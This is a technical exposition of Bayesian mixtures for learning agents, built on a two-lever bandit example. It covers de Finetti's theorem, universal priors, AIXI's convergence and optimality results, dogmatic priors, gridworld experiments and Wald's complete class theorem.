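Suppose an agent will pull lever 1 twice. If it weights A and B equally, it assigns probability 5/16 to two wins, 5/16 to two losses, 3/16 to a win then a loss, and 3/16 to a loss then a win. Every row of this table produces the same probabilities.

| Candidates | Weights |
|---|---|
| Environments A and B | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A lever that always wins, a fair lever, a lever that always loses | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 |
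| Four fixed sequences: win–win, win–loss, loss–win, loss–loss | 5/16, 3/16, 3/16, 5/16 |
| One environment with memory, which starts with an even chance and repeats its first result with probability 5/8 | 1 |

After one win, all four agents expect another with probability 5/8, but they describe their situation differently. One is now 3/4 sure of environment A. Another is 3/4 sure that the lever is fair, as it was before the pull. The agent with fixed sequences has ruled out two of them, and the agent with a single candidate has learned nothing about which environment it is in. No bet on the two pulls can distinguish these descriptions. The lists in the first two rows also give the same probabilities for three pulls. They first differ at four pulls, where the list with A and B gives four wins a probability of 41/256 and the other list gives 44/256.

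Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) point out in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* that a probability distribution over sequences can generally be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways. The choice among them does not affect the Bayes-optimal policy, which depends only on the predictions, but it can change how other agents behave. For example, Thompson sampling between environments A and B falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy, but it follows that policy exactly if the designer first merges A and B into one environment. Realizability also depends on the choice, because if A is the true environment, merging removes it from the list of hypotheses.

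### De Finetti's theorem

An agent's beliefs about a sequence are exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. "Win, win, loss" is then exactly as probable as "loss, win, win". In the 1930s de Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of wins and losses always have the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p),$$

where $k$ is the number of wins among the $n$ results and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The agent predicts as if each pull won independently with the same chance $p$, and as if $\mu$ described its uncertainty about $p$. Its beliefs are a mixture of independent, identically distributed processes. Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, proves the result without advanced machinery. For infinite sequences $\mu$ is also unique.

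A run of a million pulls with $K$ wins shows why the theorem holds. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those wins equally probable, so the first few results are like tickets drawn from a box of a million, $K$ of them winning. With so many tickets, putting the drawn ones back would barely change the odds, so the draws are almost independent, each with a chance of $K$ in a million. The agent doesn't know $K$, and averaging over its beliefs about $K$ gives the mixture. As the run grows, its beliefs about the fraction of wins converge to the distribution $\mu$.

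The weight on A can therefore be defined in terms of observations alone, as the agent's probability that the share of wins on lever 1 will approach 3/4. Two pulls can't settle whether it will, but a long enough run can come arbitrarily close to settling it.

This matters most to people who, like de Finetti, regard probability as a degree of belief. They find the phrase *unknown probability* puzzling because an agent can hardly be ignorant of its own belief. *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) uses the theorem to justify the phrase, since an agent that considers order irrelevant may act as if there were an unknown parameter. Conversely, anyone who puts a prior on an unknown chance already has exchangeable beliefs. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) therefore describes the two assumptions as logically equivalent.

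The theorem needs the infinite sequence. Suppose an agent is sure that exactly one of two pulls will win, and finds both orders equally probable. Its beliefs are exchangeable, but no mixture fits them. A mixture gives two wins zero probability only if all its weight is on $p=0$, and two losses zero probability only if all its weight is on $p=1$, so it can't do both. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) shows that a similar formula holds for every finite case if weights can be negative. In this example, a weight of 2 on a fair lever and −1/2 on each of the two certain levers gives the right probabilities, but a weight of −1/2 can't be a degree of belief.

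Ortega's agents have a finite horizon, so de Finetti's theorem covers them only if their beliefs can be extended to exchangeable beliefs about runs of any length. If the beliefs can be extended this way only to some longer finite run, a mixture still approximately describes the beliefs about a short stretch of that run, as *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) explains. Even when an exact mixture exists, a finite horizon can leave its weights undetermined, as the first two rows of the table show.

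### The rule of succession

De Finetti's theorem does not say what $\mu$ is. Pierre-Simon Laplace's choice, long before de Finetti, was to spread the weight uniformly over all values of $p$. The probability of a particular sequence with $h$ wins in $t$ pulls is then

$$\int_0^1 p^{h}(1-p)^{t-h}\,dp=\frac{h!\,(t-h)!}{(t+1)!}.$$

Dividing the probability of this sequence followed by another win by the probability of the sequence itself gives the predicted chance of a win:

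$$\frac{(h+1)!\,(t-h)!}{(t+2)!}\cdot\frac{(t+1)!}{h!\,(t-h)!}=\frac{h+1}{t+2}.$$

This is the rule of succession. It assigns probability 1/2 to a win before any pull, 2/3 after one win, and 11/12 after ten wins in ten pulls. An agent that considers only A and B never goes above 3/4, no matter how many wins it sees, because neither assigns a win a higher probability.

Uniform weights are not neutral, because they depend on how the designer describes the lever. Suppose a lever wins only if two independent parts both work, each with the same unknown chance $q$. If the designer spreads the weight uniformly over $q$ instead of over the chance of winning, $q^2$, the agent assigns probability 1/3 instead of 1/2 to a first win, and 3/5 to a second win after the first.

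An agent can also follow a rule of this kind without hypotheses about chances. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) contrasts two derivations of a family of such rules. One uses exchangeability and a Dirichlet prior, a type of prior that includes the uniform one. The other, which goes back to W. E. Johnson and Rudolf Carnap, puts conditions directly on the predictions without using a mixture.

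### Sequences with memory, and agents that act

For many processes, the order of results matters. A lever might have streaks, so that a win makes the next win more likely even for someone who knows everything about the lever. The simplest model of this is a Markov chain, in which the next result depends only on the latest one. In *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) found the corresponding symmetry for these chains, which they call partial exchangeability. It requires two sequences to be equally probable if they start in the same state and contain the same number of each kind of transition. For example, "win, win, loss, win" and "win, loss, win, win" must be equally probable because both start with a win and contain one step from win to win, one from win to loss and one from loss to win.

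Diaconis and Freedman proved that a recurrent process, one that is certain to return to its starting state infinitely often, is a mixture of Markov chains exactly when it is partially exchangeable. Without recurrence, a partially exchangeable process may not be such a mixture. For example, a lever that is certain to lose twice and then win forever is partially exchangeable, because no other sequence has the same start and the same transitions. But if a Markov chain goes from loss to loss with probability $q$, the probability that a first loss is followed by another loss and then a win is $q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/4. A mixture averages these probabilities, so it cannot reach the probability of 1 that the lever requires.

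An agent's actions influence which transitions occur, so a symmetry condition on the probabilities of whole histories would constrain the agent's policy as well as the environment. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore divides the probability of each history by the probabilities with which the policy chose the actions, which leaves the product of the input model's probabilities. The environment is a mixture of Markov decision processes if and only if this product is the same for any two histories that contain each combination of state, action and next state equally often. The theorem treats each observation as a state and requires that an agent acting uniformly at random would keep returning to the first state it observed.

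*Exploration and Correlation* (Piermont and Teper, 2019) gives a simpler condition for levers, which have no changing state. The probability of a sequence of pulls and results must stay the same when the pulls are reordered together with their results. For example, a win on lever 1 followed by a loss on lever 2 must be as probable as a loss on lever 2 followed by a win on lever 1. The condition fails if a lever wears out or an opponent punishes repetition.

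If the condition holds over an unlimited number of rounds, the agent's beliefs are those of a mixture in which every lever has a fixed chance of winning. These beliefs do not determine whether the levers tend to win in the same round. The agent sees only one lever per round, and Piermont and Teper show that its best policy does not depend on this correlation. With a short horizon, the best policy sometimes does depend on it. Suppose each of two levers will win exactly once in two rounds, and lever 1 wins in the first. Lever 2 will then lose in the second round if the levers always win together, but it has an even chance of winning if they are independent.

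### A judgement, not an axiom

De Finetti's theorem adds to the arguments for having probabilities at all by deriving the hypotheses and their weights from the agent's judgment that the order of its observations is irrelevant. The agent does not need to assume a hidden chance. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) calls this result the conceptual justification of Bayesian inference from random samples.

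But none of the rationality axioms requires this judgement. An agent that is certain lever 1 will alternate between wins and losses has beliefs that are not exchangeable. Its prices still don't expose it to a sure loss, and its degrees of belief still satisfy Cox's rules. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, de Finetti treated exchangeability as a personal judgement about the structure of a learning situation, not as a postulate of rationality.

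*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) claims that the theorem solves David Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past, because under mild conditions the agent's weights concentrate around the observed frequency. This overstates the result, since treating past and future pulls as interchangeable already assumes that they are alike. Exchangeability doesn't guarantee learning either. An agent certain that lever 1 is fair has exchangeable beliefs, and a thousand wins in a row would not change them. The theorem does show that learning from frequencies rests on a judgement of exchangeability. *Exchangeable Processes* states more precisely that, among stationary processes (those whose probabilities do not shift over time), the exchangeable ones are exactly those for which predictions depend only on past frequencies.

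Where no such symmetry holds, Jackson and colleagues propose two tests for a good list of candidates. The candidates should be *learnable*, meaning that after enough observations, the agent should predict almost as if it knew which candidate was true. Each candidate should also follow a *pattern*, meaning that early results don't help someone who already knows the candidate predict the distant future. For a coin with uniform weights over its bias, the list of biased coins passes both tests. A list of fixed sequences is not learnable, because no number of tosses lets anyone predict the next one. A single candidate that merges all the biases does not follow a pattern, because a long run of early heads changes its predictions for distant tosses. Splitting the biases into a low half and a high half fails for the same reason.

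Jackson and colleagues prove that a list passing both tests exists if new events eventually stop having permanent effects, a condition they call asymptotic mixing. The condition fails if coins with new, unknown biases keep coming into use forever. The list is unique only up to differences that fade in the distant future. The result is therefore less useful for an agent with a fixed horizon, since two equivalent lists may differ on every pull the agent makes.

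### Choosing the class and the weights

A designer who knows the problem well can write down a small class, such as A and B, or all levers with a fixed chance of paying, but that class may not contain the true environment. At the other extreme, a designer who knows almost nothing may want to include every environment that a computer could simulate. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, notes that Bayes' theorem doesn't specify the class or the prior, and argues for the computable class on the ground that it includes all of today's valid theories of physics.

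Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach in the 1960s, assigned weights by program length. Fix a universal machine $U$, a computer that can simulate any other. The universal prior probability that a sequence starts with the string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum covers the shortest inputs $p$ that make $U$ print a string beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 as much. If someone fed the machine fair coin flips instead of a program, $M(x)$ would be the probability that its output began with $x$.

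The same idea works with probabilistic candidates. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length of the shortest program that describes environment $\nu$. Hutter gives $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and these weights sum to at most 1. No algorithm can list all the computable probability distributions and nothing else, because it would have to decide which programs run forever without producing output. Leonid Levin avoided this by enlarging the class to semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the possible continuations may sum to less than the probability of what has already appeared, which allows for programs that stop printing. Hutter uses the same weights for environments that respond to an agent's actions.

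Defenders of these weights appeal first to two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data, and Ockham's razor, which favours the simplest. A more mathematical argument is that every prior over the infinite set of programs eventually favours short ones. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so weights that add up to 1 must approach zero as programs get longer. But a designer could still give a particular million-bit program more weight than all shorter ones together, so this argument is far from enough to justify the specific weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

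Hutter also defends the weights by the error bounds they give. In a deterministic environment, an agent that predicts by weighted vote makes a number of errors at most proportional to $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the true program. With simplicity weights, this bound is proportional to the program's length, and Hutter adds that no other weights would give significantly better bounds. This is a good reason not to neglect simple environments, but it is not evidence that the world is simple, since the bound is small for short programs only because the designer gave them large weights.

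The bounds do not single out Solomonoff's mixture either. They rest on dominance, which means that for each candidate, the predictor gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability the candidate gives it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* proves dominance for $M$, with a fraction of $2^{-K(\nu)}$ for candidate $\nu$. But *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) shows that some predictors dominate all of Levin's semimeasures without being universal mixtures of them.

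The choice of machine is a more serious problem. Changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor, which Hutter regards as irrelevant. But that factor can be arbitrarily large, because a designer can always build a universal machine on which any chosen environment has a very short program. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) reports that every universal mixture equals $M$ for some universal machine. A preference for short programs therefore rules out very little until someone chooses a machine. That choice can matter a great deal, because an unlucky or adversarial prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows.

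Coherence does not determine the weights, because it permits any positive weights that add up to 1. Choosing simplicity weights adds the substantive belief that a particular machine can probably describe the environment briefly. That belief may be sensible, but an agent can lack it without violating any of the axioms. One could also decline to choose a single prior.

### Chance and ignorance in a mixture of programs

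Each of Solomonoff's programs is deterministic and prints a fixed sequence, so no single program represents a lever that pays out with probability 3/4. A mixture of these programs may seem to confuse the randomness of a lever with the agent's ignorance of which lever it has.

In practice the programs fall into groups. Some open with a short piece of code for environment A or B, followed by an arbitrary string of bits. Two of these bits decide each pull, much as two symbols did in the application of Van Horn's theorem. The code for A prints a win unless both bits are 0, and the code for B prints a win only if both are 1. Each program prints one fixed sequence, but among those that open with A's code, three quarters of the weight belongs to programs that print a win next. If the two openings are equally long, the groups start with equal weight, and each result shifts weight between them exactly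 as in the ordinary mixture of A and B. The agent learns which opening is more likely, but the bits still to come remain as unpredictable as before.

Hutter states the general result that the mixture over deterministic programs is as rich, up to a constant factor, as the mixture over Levin's much larger class, because every probabilistic candidate is an average of deterministic ones.

Chance and ignorance also differ in how predictions change. After a win, an agent with even weights on A and B raises its next prediction, while an agent certain that lever 1 is fair does not. A mixture of fixed sequences can produce both patterns, since they depend only on how much weight each sequence has.

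We cannot tell from the predictions whether the remaining randomness belongs to the lever or comes from facts nobody has yet observed. The Bayes-optimal policy is the same either way. In an earlier paper, Hutter invites readers who reject objective probabilities to assume that the true environment is deterministic. But the answer does affect which candidates count as true. If lever 1 really pays at random with probability 3/4, any program that prints one fixed, endless sequence of results will almost certainly be wrong sooner or later. A list of such programs then contains no true candidate, while a list of probabilistic environments contains A.

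## How well does the mixture work when it contains the true environment?

A consistent agent can still be unsuccessful, but if its mixture gives the true environment positive weight, there is a strong guarantee on its predictions. The guarantees on its payoff are much weaker, because the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### The convergence theorem

Let $Q$ be the true environment, $w$ its prior weight and $P$ the mixture. In each cycle, take the difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to each possible observation, square these differences and add them up. Whatever policy the agent follows, the expected total of these squared errors over all cycles is at most $\ln(1/w)$:

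$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{o}\big(P(o\mid h_{<t},a_t)-Q(o\mid h_{<t},a_t)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac1w.$$

The expectation is over the histories that the policy and the true environment produce together. The right side does not depend on $T$, so the bound also holds for an agent that never stops. Solomonoff published a version of this bound for his universal mixture in 1978.

The key step is that the mixture never falls below $w$ times the truth. In the weighted sum that makes up the mixture, one term is $w$ times the probability under $Q$, and no term is negative. Therefore

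$$P(o_{\le T}\mid a_{\le T})\;\ge\;w\,Q(o_{\le T}\mid a_{\le T}).$$

Dividing and taking logarithms shows that $\ln(Q/P)$ for the whole sequence is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Both probabilities are products over cycles, so this logarithm is a sum over cycles:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{Q(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)}{P(o_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)}\;\le\;\ln\frac1w.$$

Given the history, the expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses the same steps to bound the total divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence in each cycle is at least as large as the squared error, so the same bound applies to the total squared error.

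The bound is 0.69 when $w=1/2$ and 69.3 when $w=2^{-100}$, which is roughly the weight of a hundred-bit program under simplicity weights. In the two-lever example with even weights, suppose A is true and the agent always pulls lever 1. The agent first predicts a win with probability 1/2 when the true chance is 3/4, so the squared error is 1/8. The expected total squared error over an endless run is about 0.65, just below the bound of 0.69.

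The bound also limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. If its predicted chance of a win is off by more than 0.1, the squared error exceeds 0.02. On average this happens on fewer than 35 pulls when $w=1/2$, and on fewer than 3,466 when $w=2^{-100}$.

In a deterministic environment, if the agent guesses the most likely observation and is wrong, the mixture gave the actual observation a probability of at most 1/2, so the true environment's weight at least doubles. The weight can't rise above 1, so a starting weight of $2^{-100}$ allows at most 100 wrong guesses. For a random environment with two possible observations, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* compares the agent with one that knows the true environment. If the true chances always differ from 1/2 by at least $\varepsilon$, the agent makes on average at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon$ more wrong guesses. For lever 1 in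 environment A with even weights, this limit is 2.8, and the actual average is 1 if the agent breaks ties at random.

None of these bounds limits how late the errors can occur. If two candidate environments agree for a million cycles and then differ, much of the error can come after that point.

The weights may never settle on the true environment. An agent that only ever pulls lever 2 predicts its payoffs perfectly from the start, but its weights on A and B never change, because both predict the same payoffs for that lever. The theorem guarantees that the mixture's predictions approach those of the true environment, and a false candidate that makes the same predictions doesn't prevent this.

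However, the true environment's weight does not shrink to zero. Hutter proves this using the ratio of the probability the mixture gives the history to the probability the true environment gives it. Under the true environment, this ratio is never expected to rise at the next step, like a gambler's fortune in a game that is at best fair. Such a ratio stays finite with probability 1, which keeps the true environment's weight above zero. If A is true and starts with weight 1/2, the chance that its weight ever drops as low as 1/28 is 1/27.

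### Accurate predictions, poor choices

Now suppose the agent gives A a weight of 0.1 and plans two pulls ahead in every cycle. It expects to win on lever 1 with probability 0.3, and its weight on A is well below the 5/12 at which lever 1 becomes worth trying, so it pulls lever 2. The weights stay the same, so the agent makes the same choice in the next cycle.

If A is true, the agent loses 1/4 per pull for as long as it runs, even though its squared prediction error is always zero. The convergence theorem covers only predictions about actions the agent takes. The agent never pulls lever 1, so no observation corrects its mistaken estimate of 0.3 for that lever.

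Planning further ahead helps, but for any fixed planning distance, some agents still never try lever 1. If B is true, an agent loses at least 1/4 by trying lever 1. If A is true, an agent that looks $m$ pulls ahead can gain at most $m/4$ from lever 1. So the agent never tries lever 1 when its weight on A is below $1/(m+1)$.

Bad luck can have the same effect as a low prior weight. With even weights, an agent that plans two pulls ahead starts on lever 1, but it switches to lever 2 as soon as its losses outnumber its wins, because the weight on A has then fallen to 1/4. If A is true, the agent makes this mistake with probability 1/3, and it never switches back.

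Irreversible actions are harder still. Suppose lever 3 replaces lever 1. It yields 1 on every pull in environment C, but in environment D its first pull ends all payoffs forever. Over $m$ pulls, lever 2 yields $m/2$, while lever 3 yields $m$ in C and nothing in D. Trying lever 3 therefore makes sense only if the weight on C is above 1/2, however long the run. A failed trial of lever 1 loses a fixed amount, which matters less in a longer run, but a failed trial of lever 3 loses $m/2$, which grows with the run.

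An agent with a weight of 0.4 on C never pulls lever 3, and if C is true it loses 1/2 per pull. An agent with a weight of 0.6 pulls lever 3 at once, and if D is true it also loses 1/2 per pull, while correctly predicting an endless series of zeros. No policy avoids the loss in both environments, since every policy either risks lever 3 or doesn't, so it would be unfair to count such traps against Bayesian planning in particular. It is fairer to criticize the agent stuck on lever 2 in the original example, because a few dozen trials of lever 1 would have sacrificed little reward and would almost certainly have identified the environment.

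### When the Bayes-optimal policy learns enough

Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average payoff per cycle approaches the best possible average in every candidate environment as the horizon grows. He proves that if some policy does this for a given list of candidates, the Bayes-optimal policy does too, for any choice of positive weights.

The proof is short. Let $V^*_\theta$ be the best expected payoff in candidate $\theta$, let $V^B_\theta$ be what the Bayes-optimal policy earns there, and let $V^\pi_\theta$ be what some other policy $\pi$ earns. Then

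$$w\,(V^*_Q-V^B_Q)\;\le\;\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,(V^*_\theta-V^B_\theta)\;\le\;\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,(V^*_\theta-V^\pi_\theta).$$

The first inequality holds because no policy can beat the best one in any candidate, so every term in the sum is at least zero. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average payoff. Dividing by $w$ bounds the agent's loss in the true environment by $1/w$ times the average loss of $\pi$.

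Suppose an agent with a weight of 0.1 on A plans a run of a million pulls as a whole. We can bound its loss using a simple policy that pulls lever 1 a hundred times, then keeps or abandons it depending on whether most of those pulls paid off. In B the hundred trials lose 25. In either environment the chance of a wrong majority is below 4 in a million, which adds less than 1 to the loss. The weighted average loss of this policy is about 23.4. The Bayes-optimal policy's average is no higher, and A has a weight of 0.1, so it loses at most about 234 if A is true. That is 0.0002 per pull, compared with 1/4 for the agent that plans two pulls ahead. Both agents have the same prior and differ only in how far ahead they plan.

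This version of the theorem compares separate policies, each planned for its own horizon. For a single agent that runs forever, Hutter uses discounting, which gives later rewards less weight so that their sum stays finite. The result depends on the effective horizon, the stretch of future cycles that carries most of the remaining weight. If the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, the effective horizon grows with the agent's age, and at cycle 1,000 about half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 cycles. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, so the effective horizon stays the same. The agent is then in the same position as the one that always plans two pulls ahead.

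Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, those in which some policy visits every state again and again, which excludes traps. The comparison policy acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ cycles and then follows the best policy for the transition probabilities it has estimated. The random phase is about $m^{-1/3}$ of the run, and the estimation error is about the same size. With finitely many candidates, the Bayes-optimal policy's average loss therefore shrinks at least that fast. In the discounted case, the effective horizon must also grow without limit.

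The discounted theorem also requires the comparison policies to do well when they take over from the history that the Bayes-optimal agent has produced. Doing well on their own histories is not enough, since a policy that explores thoroughly would learn things that the Bayes-optimal agent never sees. Readers have often missed this condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* says the theorem "has been a source of great confusion" because its original statement was unclear about which policy generates the history.

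Some classes, including the class of all computable environments, have no self-optimizing policy. Laurent Orseau proved a stronger result, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* restates. For every prior over this class, there is an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent's expected value, from some time on, stays 1/2 below the best available value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof begins with an environment where a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while an exploratory action leads through enough cycles without reward to use up almost the whole effective horizon. If the agent kept exploring forever, the true value of its policy at the start of each exploration would be close to zero. Since the agent learns the value of its own policy, its estimate would also approach zero. But the true environment keeps a positive weight in the mixture, so the agent can always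 expect at least a fixed positive reward from the safe action. It must therefore stop exploring at some point. A second environment can behave identically up to that point and afterwards give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that explores, but this agent never finds out because it has stopped exploring. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Other agents avoid it by exploring more than is optimal under the mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn candidate at a time, is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected reward from each point onward approaches the best available from that point. The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one lever always pays 0.99, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over a hundred pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the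 sure lever and falls 1 short of the best possible total. Thompson sampling tries about fifty of the others before it finds the right one, so it falls about 50 short.

The standard also doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. If the trap allows no further reward, the trapped agent is doing as well as any agent could from there. Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents that meet the standard may have to take actions they consider very likely to be harmful or dangerous. For a machine that must avoid fatal experiments, the Bayes-optimal agent's reluctance to explore may be preferable if its prior is sensible.

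### Priors that lock an agent in

Leike and Hutter show how much depends on that proviso. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal agent follow the policy almost regardless of what the agent observes.

A punishing environment can be added to a mixture over all computable environments, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows the chosen policy, the punishing environment produces observations with exactly the same probabilities as the original mixture. After the first deviation, every payoff in it is 0. The punishing environment has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the original mixture has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

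An agent that deviates can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, because it earns something only if the punishing environment is not the true one. An agent that obeys can expect whatever the original mixture predicts for the chosen policy, so it obeys as long as that prediction is above $\varepsilon$. Obeying produces no evidence against the punishing environment, because the two parts of the mixture give the same predictions for everything the agent sees. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

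An example with two levers shows the effect. Let A and B have equal weights, and add a third environment in which lever 2 works normally but the first pull of lever 1 ends all payoffs. Averaged over A and B, a run that starts on lever 1 is worth at most 5/8 per pull, even if the agent learns at once which of the two is true. If the third environment has a weight above 1/5, starting on lever 1 is therefore worth less than the certain 1/2 per pull from lever 2, so the agent never pulls lever 1, even if it plans a million pulls ahead.

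A dogmatic prior barely affects the guarantee for predictions. It multiplies the weight of every original candidate by at least $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this raises the bound on total squared error by $\ln 101$, or about 4.6. But the same prior can make the agent follow any policy whose expected reward under the original mixture exceeds 1 per cent of the maximum. For example, if the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would do better.

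This is why changing the universal machine matters much more for AIXI than for Solomonoff induction. A predictor with a bad prior recovers after a bounded amount of extra error, but an agent with one may never collect the evidence that would correct it. Requiring the new machine to imitate the old one using only a short translation program does not exclude dogmatic priors, because with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the program takes only 7 bits.

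For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which all policies are equally good. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, as if a hidden coin toss before each pull decided which handle operated which lever. They apply both priors to the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average payoff over computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. With a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

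Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these priors unnatural. A designer with a short list of environments can check it for such threats, but there is no accepted test of naturalness for a universal mixture. The agent with a weight of 0.1 on A stayed on the wrong lever even without any threats.

### The gridworld experiments

Early experiments on these agents used small mazes. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that runs the agents in a web browser, and Aslanides and colleagues published a selection of the results in 2017. The standard maze had ten by ten tiles. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it could sense only which neighbouring tiles were walls. It received a reward of −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with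 probability 3/4 in each cycle, but it looked like an empty tile until it gave a reward.

In the simplest set-up, the agent knew the maze and gave equal weight to one candidate environment for each possible position of the dispenser, so realizability held. Exact planning was infeasible, so the agent looked six steps ahead and estimated the value of each action from 600 sampled futures. Most comparisons averaged fifty runs of 200 cycles.

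The Bayesian agent collected much less reward than an agent that knew the dispenser's position. Its results varied widely because it found the dispenser early in some runs and wandered into distant parts of the maze in others. Thompson sampling did worse, and in fifty runs it never found the dispenser within the first fifty cycles. It kept walking to one guessed tile and waiting there for a whole planning period, although four cycles without a reward make a dispenser on that tile very unlikely. The gap narrowed when Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents the same computing time per action instead of the same number of samples, because Thompson sampling plans with only one candidate and can draw more samples.

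A third agent went through the candidates in a fixed order, acting on each until the evidence ruled it out. The first candidate put the dispenser in the starting corner. Because the dispenser gave rewards at random, no number of cycles without a reward strictly ruled this out, and the agent waited in the corner for the entire run. In a version where the dispenser gave a reward every time, the same agent beat the Bayesian one because it searched the tiles near the start first and the dispenser happened to be close.

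Aslanides also tried a dogmatic prior. The agent believed that the neighbouring tiles were probably traps with a penalty of 5 per cycle forever, while the penalty for waiting was 1. The maze contained no traps, but the agent never left its corner and collected no reward. This run illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the outcome follows arithmetically from the prior.

Two agents that sought out improbable observations and ignored reward earned more reward than the Bayesian agent. This puzzled Aslanides, who had expected the Bayesian agent to set an upper limit. Giving it a larger sampling budget did not remove the gap, and he left the gap unexplained. The theory guarantees the Bayes-optimal policy the highest payoff only on average over the hundred possible positions and with exact planning, whereas these runs used one position and a six-step planner. The two write-ups also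 give conflicting accounts of whether the Bayesian agent earned more or less reward with a second, more flexible model of the maze. The experiments are useful for showing how these agents fail, but they provide little evidence about how well exact Bayesian planning would do.

### Pareto optimality and Wald's theorem

A Bayes-optimal policy may do badly in the true environment, but Hutter proves that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. A policy that did would have a higher weighted average performance, because every candidate has positive weight, but the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest.

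He also proves a "balanced" version that limits how much a rival can gain. If a rival does worse in only one candidate, its gain in any other is at most that loss times the ratio of the two weights. For example, with even weights and two pulls, replacing the Bayes-optimal plan with "lever 2 twice" loses 7/16 in A and gains 5/16 in B.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a converse, known as the complete class theorem. If there are finitely many environments and deterministic policies, and the agent can randomize among the policies, then every Pareto-optimal policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior weights. This supports Bayesian policies without bets or axioms about belief, because even a designer who refuses to use a prior will choose a policy that is optimal under some prior, provided they don't waste payoff.

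The two-lever example shows why. Plot each plan for two pulls as a point, with its expected payoff in A on the horizontal axis and its payoff in B on the vertical axis. Choosing at random between two plans gives any point on the line between them, so the achievable points fill a polygon. Its upper right border has three corners:

| Plan | In A | In B | Bayes-optimal when the weight on A is |
|---|---|---|---|
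| Lever 2 twice | 1 | 1 | at most 5/12 |
| Lever 1, then lever 2 after a loss | 23/16 | 11/16 | from 5/12 to 3/4 |
| Lever 1 twice | 3/2 | 1/2 | at least 3/4 |

Through any point on this border we can draw a straight line that has the whole polygon on one side. The vector perpendicular to this line and pointing away from the polygon has no negative entries. If we scale it so that its entries add up to 1, they are the weights for which that point is best. With more than two environments, we use the same separation theorem that Sunehag and Hutter used for contracts instead of a drawing.

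"One pull on each lever" earns 5/4 in A and 3/4 in B. No other deterministic plan beats it in both environments, but no prior makes it optimal. By Wald's theorem, some random choice between plans must therefore beat it. For example, an agent that follows the middle plan in the table with probability 4/7 and otherwise pulls lever 2 twice also earns 5/4 in A, but earns 23/28, or about 0.82, in B.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone should hold them as beliefs. Suppose a designer wants the best guaranteed payoff over A and B and assigns no probabilities to them. The best choice is "lever 2 twice", which is also Bayes-optimal for every weight on A up to 5/12. The designer can make this choice without picking any of those weights.

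It also assumes expected utility, and that each candidate environment already assigns probabilities to observations, because it compares policies by their expected payoff in each environment. The list of environments is fixed in advance and has to contain the true one for the comparison to be relevant. With infinitely many environments, some Pareto-optimal policies may be only limits of Bayes-optimal ones, and not optimal for any prior themselves. And if a prior gives some environment zero weight, a policy can be optimal for that prior and still do needlessly badly in that environment.

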